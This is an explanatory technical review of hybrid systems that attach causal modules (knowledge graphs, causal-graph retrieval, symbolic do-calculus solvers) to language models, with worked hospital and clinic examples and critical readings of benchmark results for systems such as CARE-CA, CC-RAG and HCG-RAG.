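# Language models combined with external causal modules: designs, trade-offs and reliability

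## Causal questions and the parts attached to a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People ask them causal questions, such as whether a medicine works, why a machine broke down, or what would have happened under a different policy. In the prompted approach, some researchers let the model answer alone, using its instructions and its own reasoning. Others build a hybrid system, which connects the model to at least one causal module, a part outside the model that stores, computes or checks causal information. The module can be a database of everyday facts, a program that solves formal causal queries, a program that tests claims, or ordinary statistical software. Whether the module is worth adding depends on how the hybrid compares with a well-prompted model, and on what happens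 when the module is wrong, missing or ignored.

### Three kinds of causal question

A hypothetical hospital has records on 1,000 patients who had the same illness, half of them young and half old. Its doctors gave a new drug mostly to the old patients.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 90 of 100 recovered | 320 of 400 recovered |
| Old | 200 of 400 recovered | 40 of 100 recovered |
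| Everyone | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The bottom row shows an association between taking the drug and recovering less often. If a patient picked at random from the files took the drug, we should lower our estimate of the chance that they recovered. Of the patients who took it, 58% recovered, which is written P(recovery | drug) = 0.58.

A doctor wants to know something else: what would happen if everyone got the drug, whatever their age? That is a question about an intervention, written do(drug), where someone sets the variable from outside instead of observing it. If age is the only thing that influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, the answer is a sum over the age groups:

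P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same sum without the drug gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. So the drug helps by ten percentage points, even though the people who took it did fourteen points worse than those who didn't. The raw rates and the sums differ only in how they weight the two age groups. The raw 58% is based on four old patients for every young one, the mix among drug-takers, while the sum weights old and young equally because each makes up half of the whole group.

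A counterfactual question concerns a particular case, such as whether an old patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. The table cannot answer this, because it shows that 50% of old patients recover with the drug and 40% without it, but not how many would recover both with and without it. If everyone who would recover without the drug would also recover with it, this patient's chance of recovering without it was 40/50, or 80%. If the two groups do not overlap, the chance was zero. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), which uses a question of the same form, explains that a definite answer needs a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the underlying mechanisms.

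The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges the three kinds of question in a hierarchy, with association at the bottom and counterfactuals at the top. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The hospital table contains only information from the bottom level, so getting the ten-point answer from it required an added assumption about age.

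### Causal graphs, and what data leave open

A causal graph represents such assumptions. Its arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. The hospital's graph has three arrows: age → drug, age → recovery and drug → recovery. *Causal evidence in health decision making* stresses that a missing arrow is also an assumption, namely that there is no direct effect.

Age is a confounder here, a common cause of two other variables. If the drug works by reducing fever, then fever is a mediator, a variable on the path from drug to recovery. An analyst who compares only patients with the same fever will miss that part of the drug's effect. A collider is a common effect of two other variables. Suppose the hospital recalls everyone who took the drug, and everyone who is still ill, to a follow-up clinic. Attendance at the clinic is then a collider, because both taking the drug and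 being ill lead to it. Any clinic patient who did not take the drug must be ill, so within the clinic, taking the drug is associated with recovery even if the drug does nothing.

A rule called d-separation turns a graph into predictions of this sort. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal version. To apply the rule, one traces every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checks whether each path is open or closed. Holding a confounder or a mediator fixed closes the path that runs through it. A collider closes its path by default, and holding it (or any of its effects) fixed opens the path. If all the paths are closed, the graph implies that the two variables are independent, meaning that learning one gives no information about the other.

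Going from data back to a graph is harder, because different graphs can imply the same independence facts. *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* gives the standard example. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z all imply that X and Z are related but become independent once Y is fixed. No amount of observational data on independence can distinguish them. A CPDAG summarises such a family in one graph, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line where the direction varies. For these three graphs, the CPDAG is X — Y — Z.

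The hospital graph is harder to determine because all three variables are directly linked, which leaves no independence facts to use. Six different graphs fit, and the CPDAG consists of three lines without arrowheads. Orienting the line from age to drug takes outside knowledge, namely that taking a drug doesn't change a person's age. Text contains a lot of this kind of knowledge, which is one reason to use a language model in causal analysis.

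### What ConceptNet contains

Another source of outside knowledge is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. ConceptNet is a free example. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project launched at the MIT Media Lab in 1999 that collected everyday facts from visitors to a website. Later versions added dictionaries, other databases and facts collected through word games. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a release with over 21 million links among more than 8 million words and phrases in many languages. Most of the links (18.1 million) came from the online dictionary Wiktionary.

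Each link in ConceptNet has a start, a relation and an end, as in (dog, HasA, tail), plus a weight. For example, one record on ConceptNet's website links "example" to "explain something" by the relation UsedFor, with a weight of 1.0, and includes the contributor's name and the sentence behind the link. Several of the 36 core relations are loosely causal: Causes, CausesDesire, HasPrerequisite, MotivatedByGoal, ObstructedBy and CapableOf. But explicit causal links are scarce. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) filtered ConceptNet for them and found 16,567 cause-effect pairs, with only 1,282 distinct causes.

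"Driving causes lack of fuel" is one of those pairs. It is true enough, but much weaker than an arrow in a causal graph. An arrow joins two variables that take definite values, such as kilometres driven and litres left in the tank, within a stated set of other variables. Whoever draws it is committed to a prediction about what happens when someone changes the first variable and holds the rest fixed. The ConceptNet link joins two phrases and does not specify whose driving, how much, or in what sort of car. The phrases can also be ambiguous. Speer and colleagues keep a single general entry for the word "lead" despite its several meanings, because ordinary text is ambiguous in the same way.

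ConceptNet's "capable of" relation is an even weaker claim, since a drug that cures one patient in a hundred is capable of curing the illness. A missing arrow in a causal graph means that there is no direct effect, whereas a missing link in ConceptNet may just mean that nobody entered the fact. ConceptNet's links can also form cycles. A link can suggest an arrow worth considering, but applying d-separation to the database itself would make no sense.

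### Four places to put the module

Hybrids differ mainly in where the module is placed. Suppose someone gives a system the hospital's figures and asks whether the drug raises the chance of recovery. The correct answer is yes, by ten percentage points.

Some systems add causal facts to the prompt before the language model answers. They pick out key words such as "drug" and "recovery", fetch links from a knowledge graph and turn them into sentences for the prompt. CARE-CA, the system in *Cause and Effect* (2024), is one example. The lookup can return the wrong sense of "drug", return nothing, or get the causal direction wrong. Zečević and colleagues turned ConceptNet's causal pairs into sentences, added reversed copies, and matched new questions to the nearest sentence using one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. For a question about driving style and remaining fuel, four of five wordings led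 to the right verdict, but the plain "causes" wording matched the reversed sentence, in which lack of fuel causes driving. Even a perfect lookup may not help in the hospital case, because "medicine causes recovery" contains no information about who received the drug. The model can also fail to use the facts in its prompt.

**Computing the answer.** In this design, the language model only translates the question into a causal graph and a query. A symbolic causal solver then computes the answer, using rules such as the do-calculus, which rewrites do() expressions as ordinary probabilities. The translation is the weak point, because the solver can apply its rules correctly to a wrong graph. In the drug example, the solver returns plus ten points with the right graph. If the model reverses one arrow, writing drug → age instead of age → drug, age becomes a mediator. The solver then no longer adjusts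 for age and returns 58 minus 72, or minus fourteen. Both graphs fit the data equally well, so the data cannot reveal the error.

There is some evidence that handing the calculation to a solver is worthwhile. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analysed wrong answers from a method that prompts models to write out the graph and then reason from it. It attributed 86% of the errors to the inference step, which a solver would take over. But its questions state every causal link outright, and translation errors should be more common with texts that don't, such as hospital reports.

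In some designs, the language model proposes a claim or formula, and a causal checker tests whether it follows from a given graph. For example, "compare 58% with 72%" fails as a formula for do(drug) because it leaves the path through age open, while the sum over age groups passes. If the check fails, the model can try again. However, if the graph is wrong, the checker will approve the wrong formula. It may also approve a formula that is correct for a different question from the one asked. The check may not cover the model's later steps, such as the arithmetic and the final sentence.

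**Running the analysis.** In this design, statistical software does the main analysis, working from the patient files, and the language model acts as an adviser or an operator. An adviser supplies background knowledge. For the hospital, a causal discovery program, which infers graphs from data, returns three lines without arrowheads, and the model adds the fact that drugs do not change age. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Long and colleagues in which language models acted as imperfect experts to help choose among equivalent graphs. An operator writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model can give a false direction as an adviser, or leave age out of the regression or misread the output as an operator. In either role, it cannot adjust for how ill the patients were if the hospital never recorded it. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning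 Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds that many real causal relations are implicit, which makes complete and accurate graphs hard to build.

### The prompted alternative and the "causal parrots" dispute

Prompting can imitate much of this without any module. CausalCoT, the 2023 method whose errors Chen and colleagues examined, instructs the model to extract the graph, classify the query, collect the given numbers, write the problem formally and solve it, all in its own text. On CounterBench, where guessing scores 50%, it raised GPT-4o from 52.8% to 75.8% but did not improve GPT-3.5. *C²P* (Bagheri and Alinejad, 2024) presents a similar procedure, designed to run without external tools, and reports gains of over 30.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 25.9% for LLaMA 3.1 on a synthetic test. Outperforming a model given only the bare question is therefore weak evidence that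 a hybrid's module is useful.

Some of the interest in causal modules goes back to April 2023, when Zhang, Bauer and colleagues judged in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* that language models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge or support high-stakes decisions with enough precision. They suggested adding "explicit and implicit causal modules".

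Zečević and colleagues went further and called the models causal parrots. They start from a theorem that observational data alone, with no causal assumptions, cannot determine the answers to interventional questions. More data and bigger models should not remove that limit. Yet models often answer causal questions correctly, and they suggest this is because text already contains causal facts. For example, a model can learn that altitude affects temperature from an encyclopedia sentence, without the measurements a scientist could take in many places. They conjecture that whenever a model gives a right causal answer, the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They concede that they could not test most of this, because tracing the facts in the training data and showing that they minimise the error looked infeasible or close to it.

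The experiments tested whether models give correct causal answers, and GPT-4 improved on earlier models more clearly in one test than in the other. On 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, though the questions may have been in its training data, and GPT-3 also reached 100% after seeing a few worked examples. The models did less well at recovering published causal graphs from the variable names alone. Measured by the number of wrong edges, GPT-4 beat GPT-3 on only one of the five graphs for which both had scores.

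Kıcıman and colleagues reached a much more favourable verdict in the same year. According to *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, they found that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed the best existing causal algorithms at graph discovery and counterfactual inference. Zečević and colleagues replied that the two sets of results are compatible. Models had scored highly on a well-known collection of 108 cause-effect pairs, which includes altitude and temperature, but they saw only the names of the variables, not the measurements. The counterfactual result has a similar limit. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that the benchmark behind it typically gives a single premise and asks what would have happened without that premise.

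Another early result, in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023), does not clearly support either side. On one set of event pairs, GPT-4 recognised 94.7% of the causal pairs but only 41.4% of the non-causal ones, so it labelled more than half of the non-causal pairs as causal. Simple recall of stored facts would not obviously produce this bias. The paper attributes it to the training text, which reports causal connections far more often than it reports their absence.

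*RAudit* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether language models reason about causes or only repeat causal claims from their training data. How far someone building a hybrid can rely on the language model depends largely on the kind of question. A model can recall that altitude affects temperature, but a table of data from an invented hospital won't be in its training data, so it has to reason about the table or pass the work to something that can.

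### The benchmarks

Four tests come up repeatedly in this literature.

- COPA (2011) describes an everyday event and asks which of two alternatives is its more plausible cause or effect.
- CLadder (2023) is a generator of yes/no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, which builds a correct graph (the reference graph) for each item and computes the answer from it.
- Corr2Cause, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, lists the correlations and independences among up to six variables and asks whether a causal claim must then hold, which it does only if it is true in every graph that fits.
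- CounterBench (2025) has 1,200 yes/no counterfactual questions about chains of events with nonsense names, so that remembered facts are no help.

Prompted models have largely caught up with one of these. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, report that current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, although they suspect that the models rely on regularities in how the generator phrases its questions. Either way, a hybrid now has little room to show an advantage on that test.

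## Benchmark comparisons of models given retrieved causal knowledge

When a causal module only adds facts to the prompt, the obvious test is to run a benchmark with and without those facts. Several teams have run similar tests since 2024, some with ConceptNet and others with graphs built from documents. Most report gains, but these tend to be small, and few of the experiments show which part of the system produced them.

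### CARE-CA step by step

*Cause and Effect* explains its system, CARE-CA, with the sentence "After heavy rain, the streets were flooded." The system handles it as follows:

1. It picks out the concepts rain, flood and street.
2. It looks them up in ConceptNet and finds a link stating that rain is capable of causing flooding.
3. It turns the link into a sentence for the prompt: "Rain is capable of causing flooding, especially in urban areas with poor drainage."
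4. It adds a counterfactual, here a question about whether the streets would still flood if the city had better drainage.
5. It sends all this to the language model along with the task, and the model answers.

The drainage remark in step 3 is not part of the ConceptNet link. A language model probably wrote it. If so, some of the added knowledge came from the same kind of model the module is supposed to help.

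CARE-CA's counterfactual step only adds text to the prompt, although the paper presents it as a way to test the model's causal inferences. No program works out whether the streets would have stayed dry or compares the model's final answer with the counterfactual. CARE-CA therefore has no causal checker, and it has no causal graph that a checker could use to test claims.

The added text can also be irrelevant to the question. The paper prints a prompt for a COPA question that asks whether someone's body cast a shadow over the grass because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut. The counterfactual in this prompt is that if the grass were on fire, the shadow would be the least of the speaker's worries, which doesn't help in choosing between the two options. The prompt also has notes in brackets after the options, to the effect that the sun provided the light for the shadow and that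 cutting grass has nothing to do with shadows. If the real prompts included notes like these, they gave away the answer, but the notes may be there only for the reader.

### CARE-CA's scores

The experiments compared CARE-CA with ten models that had no such additions, from BERT (2018) to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. The tests were COPA, CLadder, e-CARE (causal questions with explanations), Com2Sense (commonsense statements), TimeTravel (how a story changes if an early event is different) and CausalNet, which the paper introduces. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

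| Test | CARE-CA | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 76.0 | 73.3 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 |
| e-CARE | 85.9 | 84.0 (T5) | 1.9 |
| CLadder | 63.0 | 60.0 (T5) | 3.0 |
| Com2Sense | 67.1 | 65.8 (Gemini Pro) | 1.3 |
| TimeTravel | 69.4 | 68.7 (RoBERTa) | 0.7 |
| CausalNet | 94.6 | 94.2 (T5) | 0.4 |

All six gaps favour CARE-CA. The chance of six coin flips all coming up heads is 1 in 64, so this is some evidence that the additions help a little. For lack of computing power, the team ran CARE-CA only on the best decoder for each dataset. (Decoders are models that generate text, and the paper counts T5 among them.) In five of the six rows, the best rival is therefore apparently the same model without the additions, which is the right comparison for testing them. But the results don't show whether the additions would help any other model.

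The individual gaps are small compared with the luck of the draw. COPA has 1,000 questions, and the paper held back a quarter of its data for testing, which makes about 250. The standard error of a score of 76% on 250 questions is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 250) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

A different random set of 250 questions would typically shift the score by about as much as the whole gain. If each of the paper's three runs sampled a new quarter of the questions, averaging them would reduce the error to about 1.6 points.

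This calculation somewhat understates the evidence for CARE-CA's gain, because two systems that answer the same questions share much of the chance variation in their scores. The significance of the gain therefore depends on how often their results differ. A gain of 2.7 points on 250 questions is a net gain of about seven questions, which would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two systems gave different results on about ten questions or fewer. If they differed on 25, splitting 16 to 9, chance could easily explain the gain.

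The results table also appears to contain errors. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are flagged), and it can never exceed the average of the two. On e-CARE, the table lists a precision of 84.6 and a recall of 82.9 for CARE-CA, but an F1 of 88.8. On TimeTravel, it lists 20.2 and 13.5, but an F1 of 40.1. Averaging over three runs cannot produce these combinations. The accuracy figures may still be right, but relying on a margin of one or two points requires more careful reporting.

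The text and the table are also inconsistent about which model did best on TimeTravel. According to the text, CARE-CA improved slightly on the best decoders but, "due to information overload", could not match ALBERT, a small model that scored 68%. In the table, CARE-CA scored 69.4, which is above ALBERT and more than six points above the best decoder. If the text is right, CARE-CA won on only five of the six tests. The overload explanation is a guess, since the paper does not vary the number of added facts.

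CausalNet is weak evidence for a different reason. GPT-4 wrote 1,500 scenarios, which researchers filtered down to 1,000, checking a subset by hand. T5, a model several years older than GPT-4, scored 94.2%, while Llama 2 scored 27.3%. This suggests that T5 could learn the pattern of GPT-4's scenarios by training on three quarters of them. With the remaining quarter as the test set, CARE-CA's lead of 0.4 points amounts to one question.

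Even if the gains are real, they do not show that ConceptNet is useful. CARE-CA adds the ConceptNet sentence, the counterfactual and a tailored prompt all at once, and the paper reports no experiment that removes one of them to measure its contribution. Any of the three could explain a gain of two points, and so could the extra length of the prompt. A run with ConceptNet sentences about an unrelated topic would have helped to separate these explanations.

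The CLadder result is the hardest to attribute to ConceptNet, because CLadder's answers depend on the probabilities stated in each question, which ConceptNet's links between everyday concepts cannot supply. CARE-CA's score of 63% is also not far above guessing, and well below what current reasoning models score on this test without any module.

### Building a graph from documents

ConceptNet covers everyday life, so it is not much use for questions about a rare disease or last month's markets. The usual method for those is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program cuts documents into passages, finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, and pastes them into the prompt. Plain RAG picks each passage separately, so it can miss a chain of causes whose steps are in different documents. Several systems try to solve this by building a causal graph from the documents and retrieving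 chains from it.

For *CC-RAG*, Parekh, Jiang and Han (2025) collected 20 documents on Bitcoin prices and 20 on Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder. GPT-4o extracted triples of cause, relation and effect from these documents, including links that the text only implied. This produced 172 triples for Bitcoin and 419 for Gaucher disease, which the system joins into a graph without cycles. The system matches the key words in a user's question to points in the graph. A language model classifies the question as being about causes or effects, and the system follows the graph's arrows backwards for causes or forwards for effects. The model then picks the chain that best answers the question and writes an answer with a justification.

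*GraphRAG-Causal* uses a language model to decide whether a news sentence states a causal relation. Haque, Hani and colleagues (2025) tagged about 1,000 sentences by hand, marking the cause, the effect and any trigger words such as "due to", and stored the resulting 1,021 events in a graph database. For each new sentence, the system finds similar stored events and shows them to the language model as worked examples.

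CogniRAG (He, 2026) uses links that can join more than two things, so a single link can state that three causes together produce an effect. It has special link types for chains, feedback loops, points where someone could intervene, and tipping points. A language model extracts the links and rates their strength from 1 to 10. The model also writes counterfactual scenarios with confidence levels and stores them alongside the links. The strength ratings and confidence levels are the model's own estimates, not based on data or a causal solver. Because the graph allows feedback loops, it is not the kind of causal graph that standard solvers need.

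| System | Model that answers | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-RAG | GPT-4o | plain RAG | 23 human votes to 11 |
| CC-RAG | Llama 3.1 8B | plain RAG | 30 human votes to 7 |
| GraphRAG-Causal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 20 examples | a trained classifier | F1 of 82.2 against 83.5 |
| CogniRAG | Llama 3.1 70B | HyperRAG, which has no causal link types | 77–80 against 72–75, scored by GPT-4o-mini |

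None of the three papers includes an ablation of the causal links, so the gains belong to each system as a whole.

### What the gains measure

CC-RAG's human evaluation combines votes on 18 Bitcoin questions and 25 Gaucher questions. With GPT-4o, CC-RAG won 23 votes to 11, which is suggestive, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. The 30 to 7 result with Llama is much more convincing. However, GPT-4o also built the graph in the Llama experiment, so Llama with CC-RAG could draw on a stronger model's reading of the documents, while Llama with plain RAG had to read the raw passages itself. Some of CC-RAG's advantage with Llama may therefore come from GPT-4o rather than from the causal structure.

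The automatic scores favour CC-RAG too, but two of the three measure only style, through the share of words that carry content and the variety of words used. The third compares each system's causal chain with a reference chain written by hand. With GPT-4o, CC-RAG scored 0.90 against 0.73 for plain RAG on Bitcoin, and 0.88 against 0.77 on Gaucher disease. This measure suits a system designed to output chains, and a chain can be worded like the reference but still contain incorrect causal links.

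These experiments also show little about the prompted approach. GPT-4o without documents scored 0.75 on Gaucher disease, almost the same as plain RAG. On Bitcoin, the paper gave it zero on every measure because the questions concerned events after its training data ended. That half of the experiment shows only that documents help with recent news.

One of the Bitcoin questions was how Andrew Yang's support for blockchain technology influenced Bitcoin's adoption. Plain RAG's answer was that its passages did not mention him. CC-RAG's answer was that he had raised awareness and helped legitimise the technology, which "likely contributed" to acceptance. Parekh and colleagues count CC-RAG's answer mainly as a strength, though they add that the system sometimes generalises from weak evidence. If the documents did not mention Yang, plain RAG gave the better answer. When a graph always contains some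 path between two points, the model can more easily produce a causal explanation that nobody has checked.

The paper's case study on a severe form of type 1 diabetes has a similar problem. A model given a graph that experts made from one paragraph could not connect susceptibility genes to timely treatment. CC-RAG made its own graph from the same paragraph and found a path from the genes to the disease, then to early diagnosis and timely treatment. But having a disease does not by itself cause an early diagnosis, so the experts may have been right to leave out the arrow from disease to early diagnosis.

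In GraphRAG-Causal, the graph contributes very little to the search. The system ranks stored events by the formula

score = α × similarity + β × S

where similarity compares the meaning of the two sentences, α and β are fixed weights, and S is 1 if the stored event has any cause, effect or trigger attached and 0 otherwise. The stored events all come from sentences that the annotators had tagged with these things, so S should be 1 for practically every event. Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The search is in effect an ordinary one for similar sentences, and the result tests whether well-chosen examples help.

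Retrieved examples do seem to help GraphRAG-Causal. Its F1 score rose from 77.7 with five examples to 82.2 with 20 and peaked at 82.9 with 40. All of these are below the 83.5 of a classifier trained on the Causal News Corpus, the source of the sentences. GraphRAG-Causal gets close to that score without any training, although it did need 1,000 hand-tagged sentences. One possible flaw is that the stored and test sentences come from the same corpus. In the paper's worked example, the top match for a sentence is the sentence itself, so any overlap between the two sets would inflate the scores.

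CogniRAG was compared with the most demanding baseline, HyperRAG, which also uses links between several things and lacks only the causal types. The test used 480 generated questions on 33 documents in medicine, political science, computer science and finance. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on five qualities. CogniRAG led by about five points in every field but answered more slowly. Its largest gains were in logical coherence and "empowerment". A judge may well score an answer full of causal language higher on these two qualities, whether or not the answer is correct. Many of the questions are also not causal, such as one about the definition of inter-rater reliability.

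The difference is smaller on the more objective measures. Faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, was 69.5% for plain RAG, 81.9% for HyperRAG and 83.7% for CogniRAG. HyperRAG, which has no causal link types, therefore achieved 12.4 of CogniRAG's 14.2-point gain over plain RAG. The remaining 1.8 points are about the size of HyperRAG's variation between runs (1.9). Agreement with verified facts rose by only 1.2 points. The experiments also leave out CausalRAG, a 2025 system whose limitations CogniRAG was meant to overcome.

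CogniRAG's lead shrank to 3.3–4.3 points with Qwen-Plus and 3.2–3.7 points with Mistral Large 2. For Qwen-Plus, He suggests that the model's better factual knowledge leaves less room for improvement. CC-RAG's larger margin with Llama than with GPT-4o fits this explanation, so gains measured on a 2024 model may overstate what the same graph would add to a current one.

The 2026 survey *Beyond the Parameters* reports that causal retrieval improves faithfulness and precision over plain RAG, but it cites only one paper in support, the one that introduced CausalRAG. In *CausalRAG2*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to that system. They argue that graphs which match entities without modelling causes lead to spurious answers, and they report consistent gains over such graphs.

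### An ablation on a newer model

The most informative comparison is *Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, July 2026), which uses gpt-5.4-mini. Its system, HCG-RAG, limits the causal graph to a fixed list of quantities that matter in a field, such as how well a treatment works for a given cancer. A language model draws up the list, then records causal links between those quantities as arrows in the graph, and the system attaches the supporting passages to each link. For a new question, the system finds the closest quantities, follows the arrows for up to four steps and collects the attached passages. The answering model sees only these passages, not the arrows.

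Because the graph and the text are separate, the team could vary what the model received. The table shows how correct a second language model rated the answers, from 0 to 100, when it compared them with reference answers. The HCG-RAG row is for the version of the graph used in the ablation.

| What the model received | Medicine | Epilepsy | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages chosen by HCG-RAG's causal graph | 66.8 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
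| Material chosen by Fast-GraphRAG, a graph of entities without a causal schema | 69.0 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| The five most similar passages (plain RAG) | 60.8 | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| The whole collection | 50.5 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Only the graph's names and links | 48.0 | not reported | not reported |

On medical questions, choosing passages with the causal graph raised the score by six points over plain RAG. Replacing those passages with only the graph's names and links lowered it by almost 19 points, to below plain RAG. Saouda and colleagues conclude that the graph helps select text, but that the model doesn't reason well from the graph itself. This matters for CARE-CA, whose ConceptNet links also contain very little detail. It also seems to conflict with the result for CC-RAG, which passes chains to the model and still beat plain RAG. The measures may explain the difference, because CC-RAG's automatic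 test scored similarity to a reference chain, while the medical test scored whether individual facts were right, and chains leave out most of the facts.

The results support organising the material in some way, but they don't particularly support organising it by cause and effect. Fast-GraphRAG, which has no causal schema, came out ahead on medicine and well ahead on novels. On epilepsy, the causal graph tied for the best score with Microsoft's GraphRAG (60.6), which sorts entities into groups and summarises each group. One could test whether the links need to be causal by replacing HCG-RAG's causal links with links between things that are merely mentioned together, while keeping the rest of the system the same. The causal graph is also more practical for an expert to read through and correct, because it needs only a few hundred to about 1,600 quantities, while the other graphs have 4,000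 to 6,000 entities. Nobody has yet audited its links one by one.

### Coverage, relevance and overload

The same table contains the best evidence on information overload. The model scored ten points lower with the whole medical collection than with five passages, even though the collection includes every passage that plain RAG could have retrieved. Extra text can therefore harm even a 2026 model's performance. But on epilepsy and on novels, the model scored about five points higher with the whole collection than with the five most similar passages. Four in five of the epilepsy questions need several steps of reasoning, and the passages that resemble such a question often don't contain the intermediate steps. Plain RAG then omits essential information, which lowers the score more than the extra text does.

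GraphRAG-Causal's results with a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, suggest that the relevance of the examples matters as well as their number. The F1 score fell from 81.1 with 30 examples to 78.5 with 50, as the model labelled more non-causal sentences as causal. That drop is not much larger than the spread between runs with 30 examples (79.9 to 81.5). Changing the similarity threshold had a clearer effect. With a maximum of 30 examples, accuracy was 78.2% when the system accepted only close matches and 74.1% when it accepted loose ones. The strict setting may also have returned fewer examples, so the effects of relevance and quantity are hard to separate.

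Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Causals*, built a graph of 1.27 million links from news reports and measured how quickly a search spreads. From 100 sampled starting points, a search reached an average of 13 other items in one step, 431 in two and 4,425 in three. The medians were 1, 20 and 1,255. A system that stops after one step will therefore often find almost nothing, but three steps give it more than it can use.

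Keeping only the causal links breaks up the graph. Explicit causal claims make up 1.23% of the links in *Causals*. On their own, they form 5,784 separate pieces, the largest of which contains a quarter of the items they link. In the full graph, 91% of the items are connected. Tracing how a blocked shipping route affects a factory requires links such as "supplies" and "input to", which are not causal claims but show where an effect could travel. Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. Lin and colleagues have no estimate of how many of their links are correct, but if nine in ten were, and the mistakes were independent, 73% of three-step chains would be entirely correct.

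The retrieval systems in the medical test by Saouda and colleagues handled this trade-off differently. Microsoft's GraphRAG, in a mode that draws on summaries of the whole collection, covered the most reference facts on summary and creative questions (64.9%) but had the lowest overall correctness (57.3). Fast-GraphRAG had the highest correctness (69.0) but covered only 52.5% of the facts. A medium-sized HCG-RAG graph came close to the best on both, with a correctness of 67.9 and coverage of 61.6%. A doctor who wants one fact and an analyst who wants an overview would reasonably choose different systems.

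All these systems lack a good test of whether a fact matters to the answer. *CARA* (2026) points out that graph retrieval mostly selects evidence because its wording or its place in the graph fits the question, without checking whether the answer depends on it. The remark about burning grass in CARE-CA's prompt fits in both ways, since it mentions the grass and the shadow. To judge whether a graph helps, Lin and colleagues recommend giving the model the same retrieved records once as a graph and once as ordinary text, with the same length limit. Any remaining difference would then come from the structure rather than from extra information.

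## Formal guarantees of causal solvers and checkers

In the retrieval systems, the language model still works out the answer, so nothing ensures that it uses the added facts correctly. A symbolic causal solver computes the answer itself, and that answer must be correct if the graph, query and probabilities are correct, because every rule the solver applies has been proved. A causal checker offers a similar guarantee for a formula that the language model proposes. Benchmark scores cannot establish guarantees this strong. However, the proofs do not cover the language model's translation of the question into a graph and a query.

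### How a solver reaches its answer

Suppose a clinic gives a preventive drug mostly to patients at high risk of hospital admission. Risk (Z) influences both who takes the drug (X) and who is admitted (Y), and the drug may also influence admission. The causal graph therefore has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

| Risk group | Share of patients | Take the drug | Admitted without the drug | Admitted with the drug |
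|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Z = 0) | 50% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| High (Z = 1) | 50% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

Someone asks whether the drug raises the chance of admission. A solver goes through these steps:

1. It reads the graph and the formal query, here P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)).
2. It decides whether the query is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the available data allow only one answer.
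3. If the query is identifiable, the solver derives a formula without any do() in it, which ordinary data are enough to calculate.
4. It computes the result and converts it into a yes or a no.
5. If the query is not identifiable, it reports that the data cannot answer the question.

The second and third steps can use Pearl's do-calculus, whose three rules turn one causal expression into another of equal value. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules in full. Below, A stands for variables someone has already set from outside, B for the variables in question, and C for anything else the analyst has observed.

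1. P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c). An analyst can ignore an observation that carries no further information about the outcome. The test is whether A and C d-separate B from Y after one deletes the arrows into A.
2. P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c). Setting B is equivalent to seeing it if B and Y are linked only through B's own effects. The test is the same, but one deletes the arrows into A and the arrows out of B.
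3. P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c). An analyst can ignore an intervention that has no effect on the outcome. Here one deletes the arrows into A, and also the arrows into any member of B that does not lead to a variable in C.

For the clinic, the solver starts from P(y | do(x)) and splits it by risk group, which takes only ordinary probability. This gives the sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)). Rule 3 replaces P(z | do(x)) with P(z), because giving people the drug does not change the risk they already had. Rule 2 replaces P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z), because holding risk fixed closes the only path between drug and admission that does not start with the drug's own effects. The result is the back-door adjustment formula:

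P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The formula works for any set of variables Z that contains no effects of X and blocks every path from X to Y that begins with an arrow into X. Each group must also include some people who took the drug and some who did not. With the clinic's figures, the chance of admission is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40 if everyone takes the drug and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50 if nobody does. The effect is −0.10, so the answer is no.

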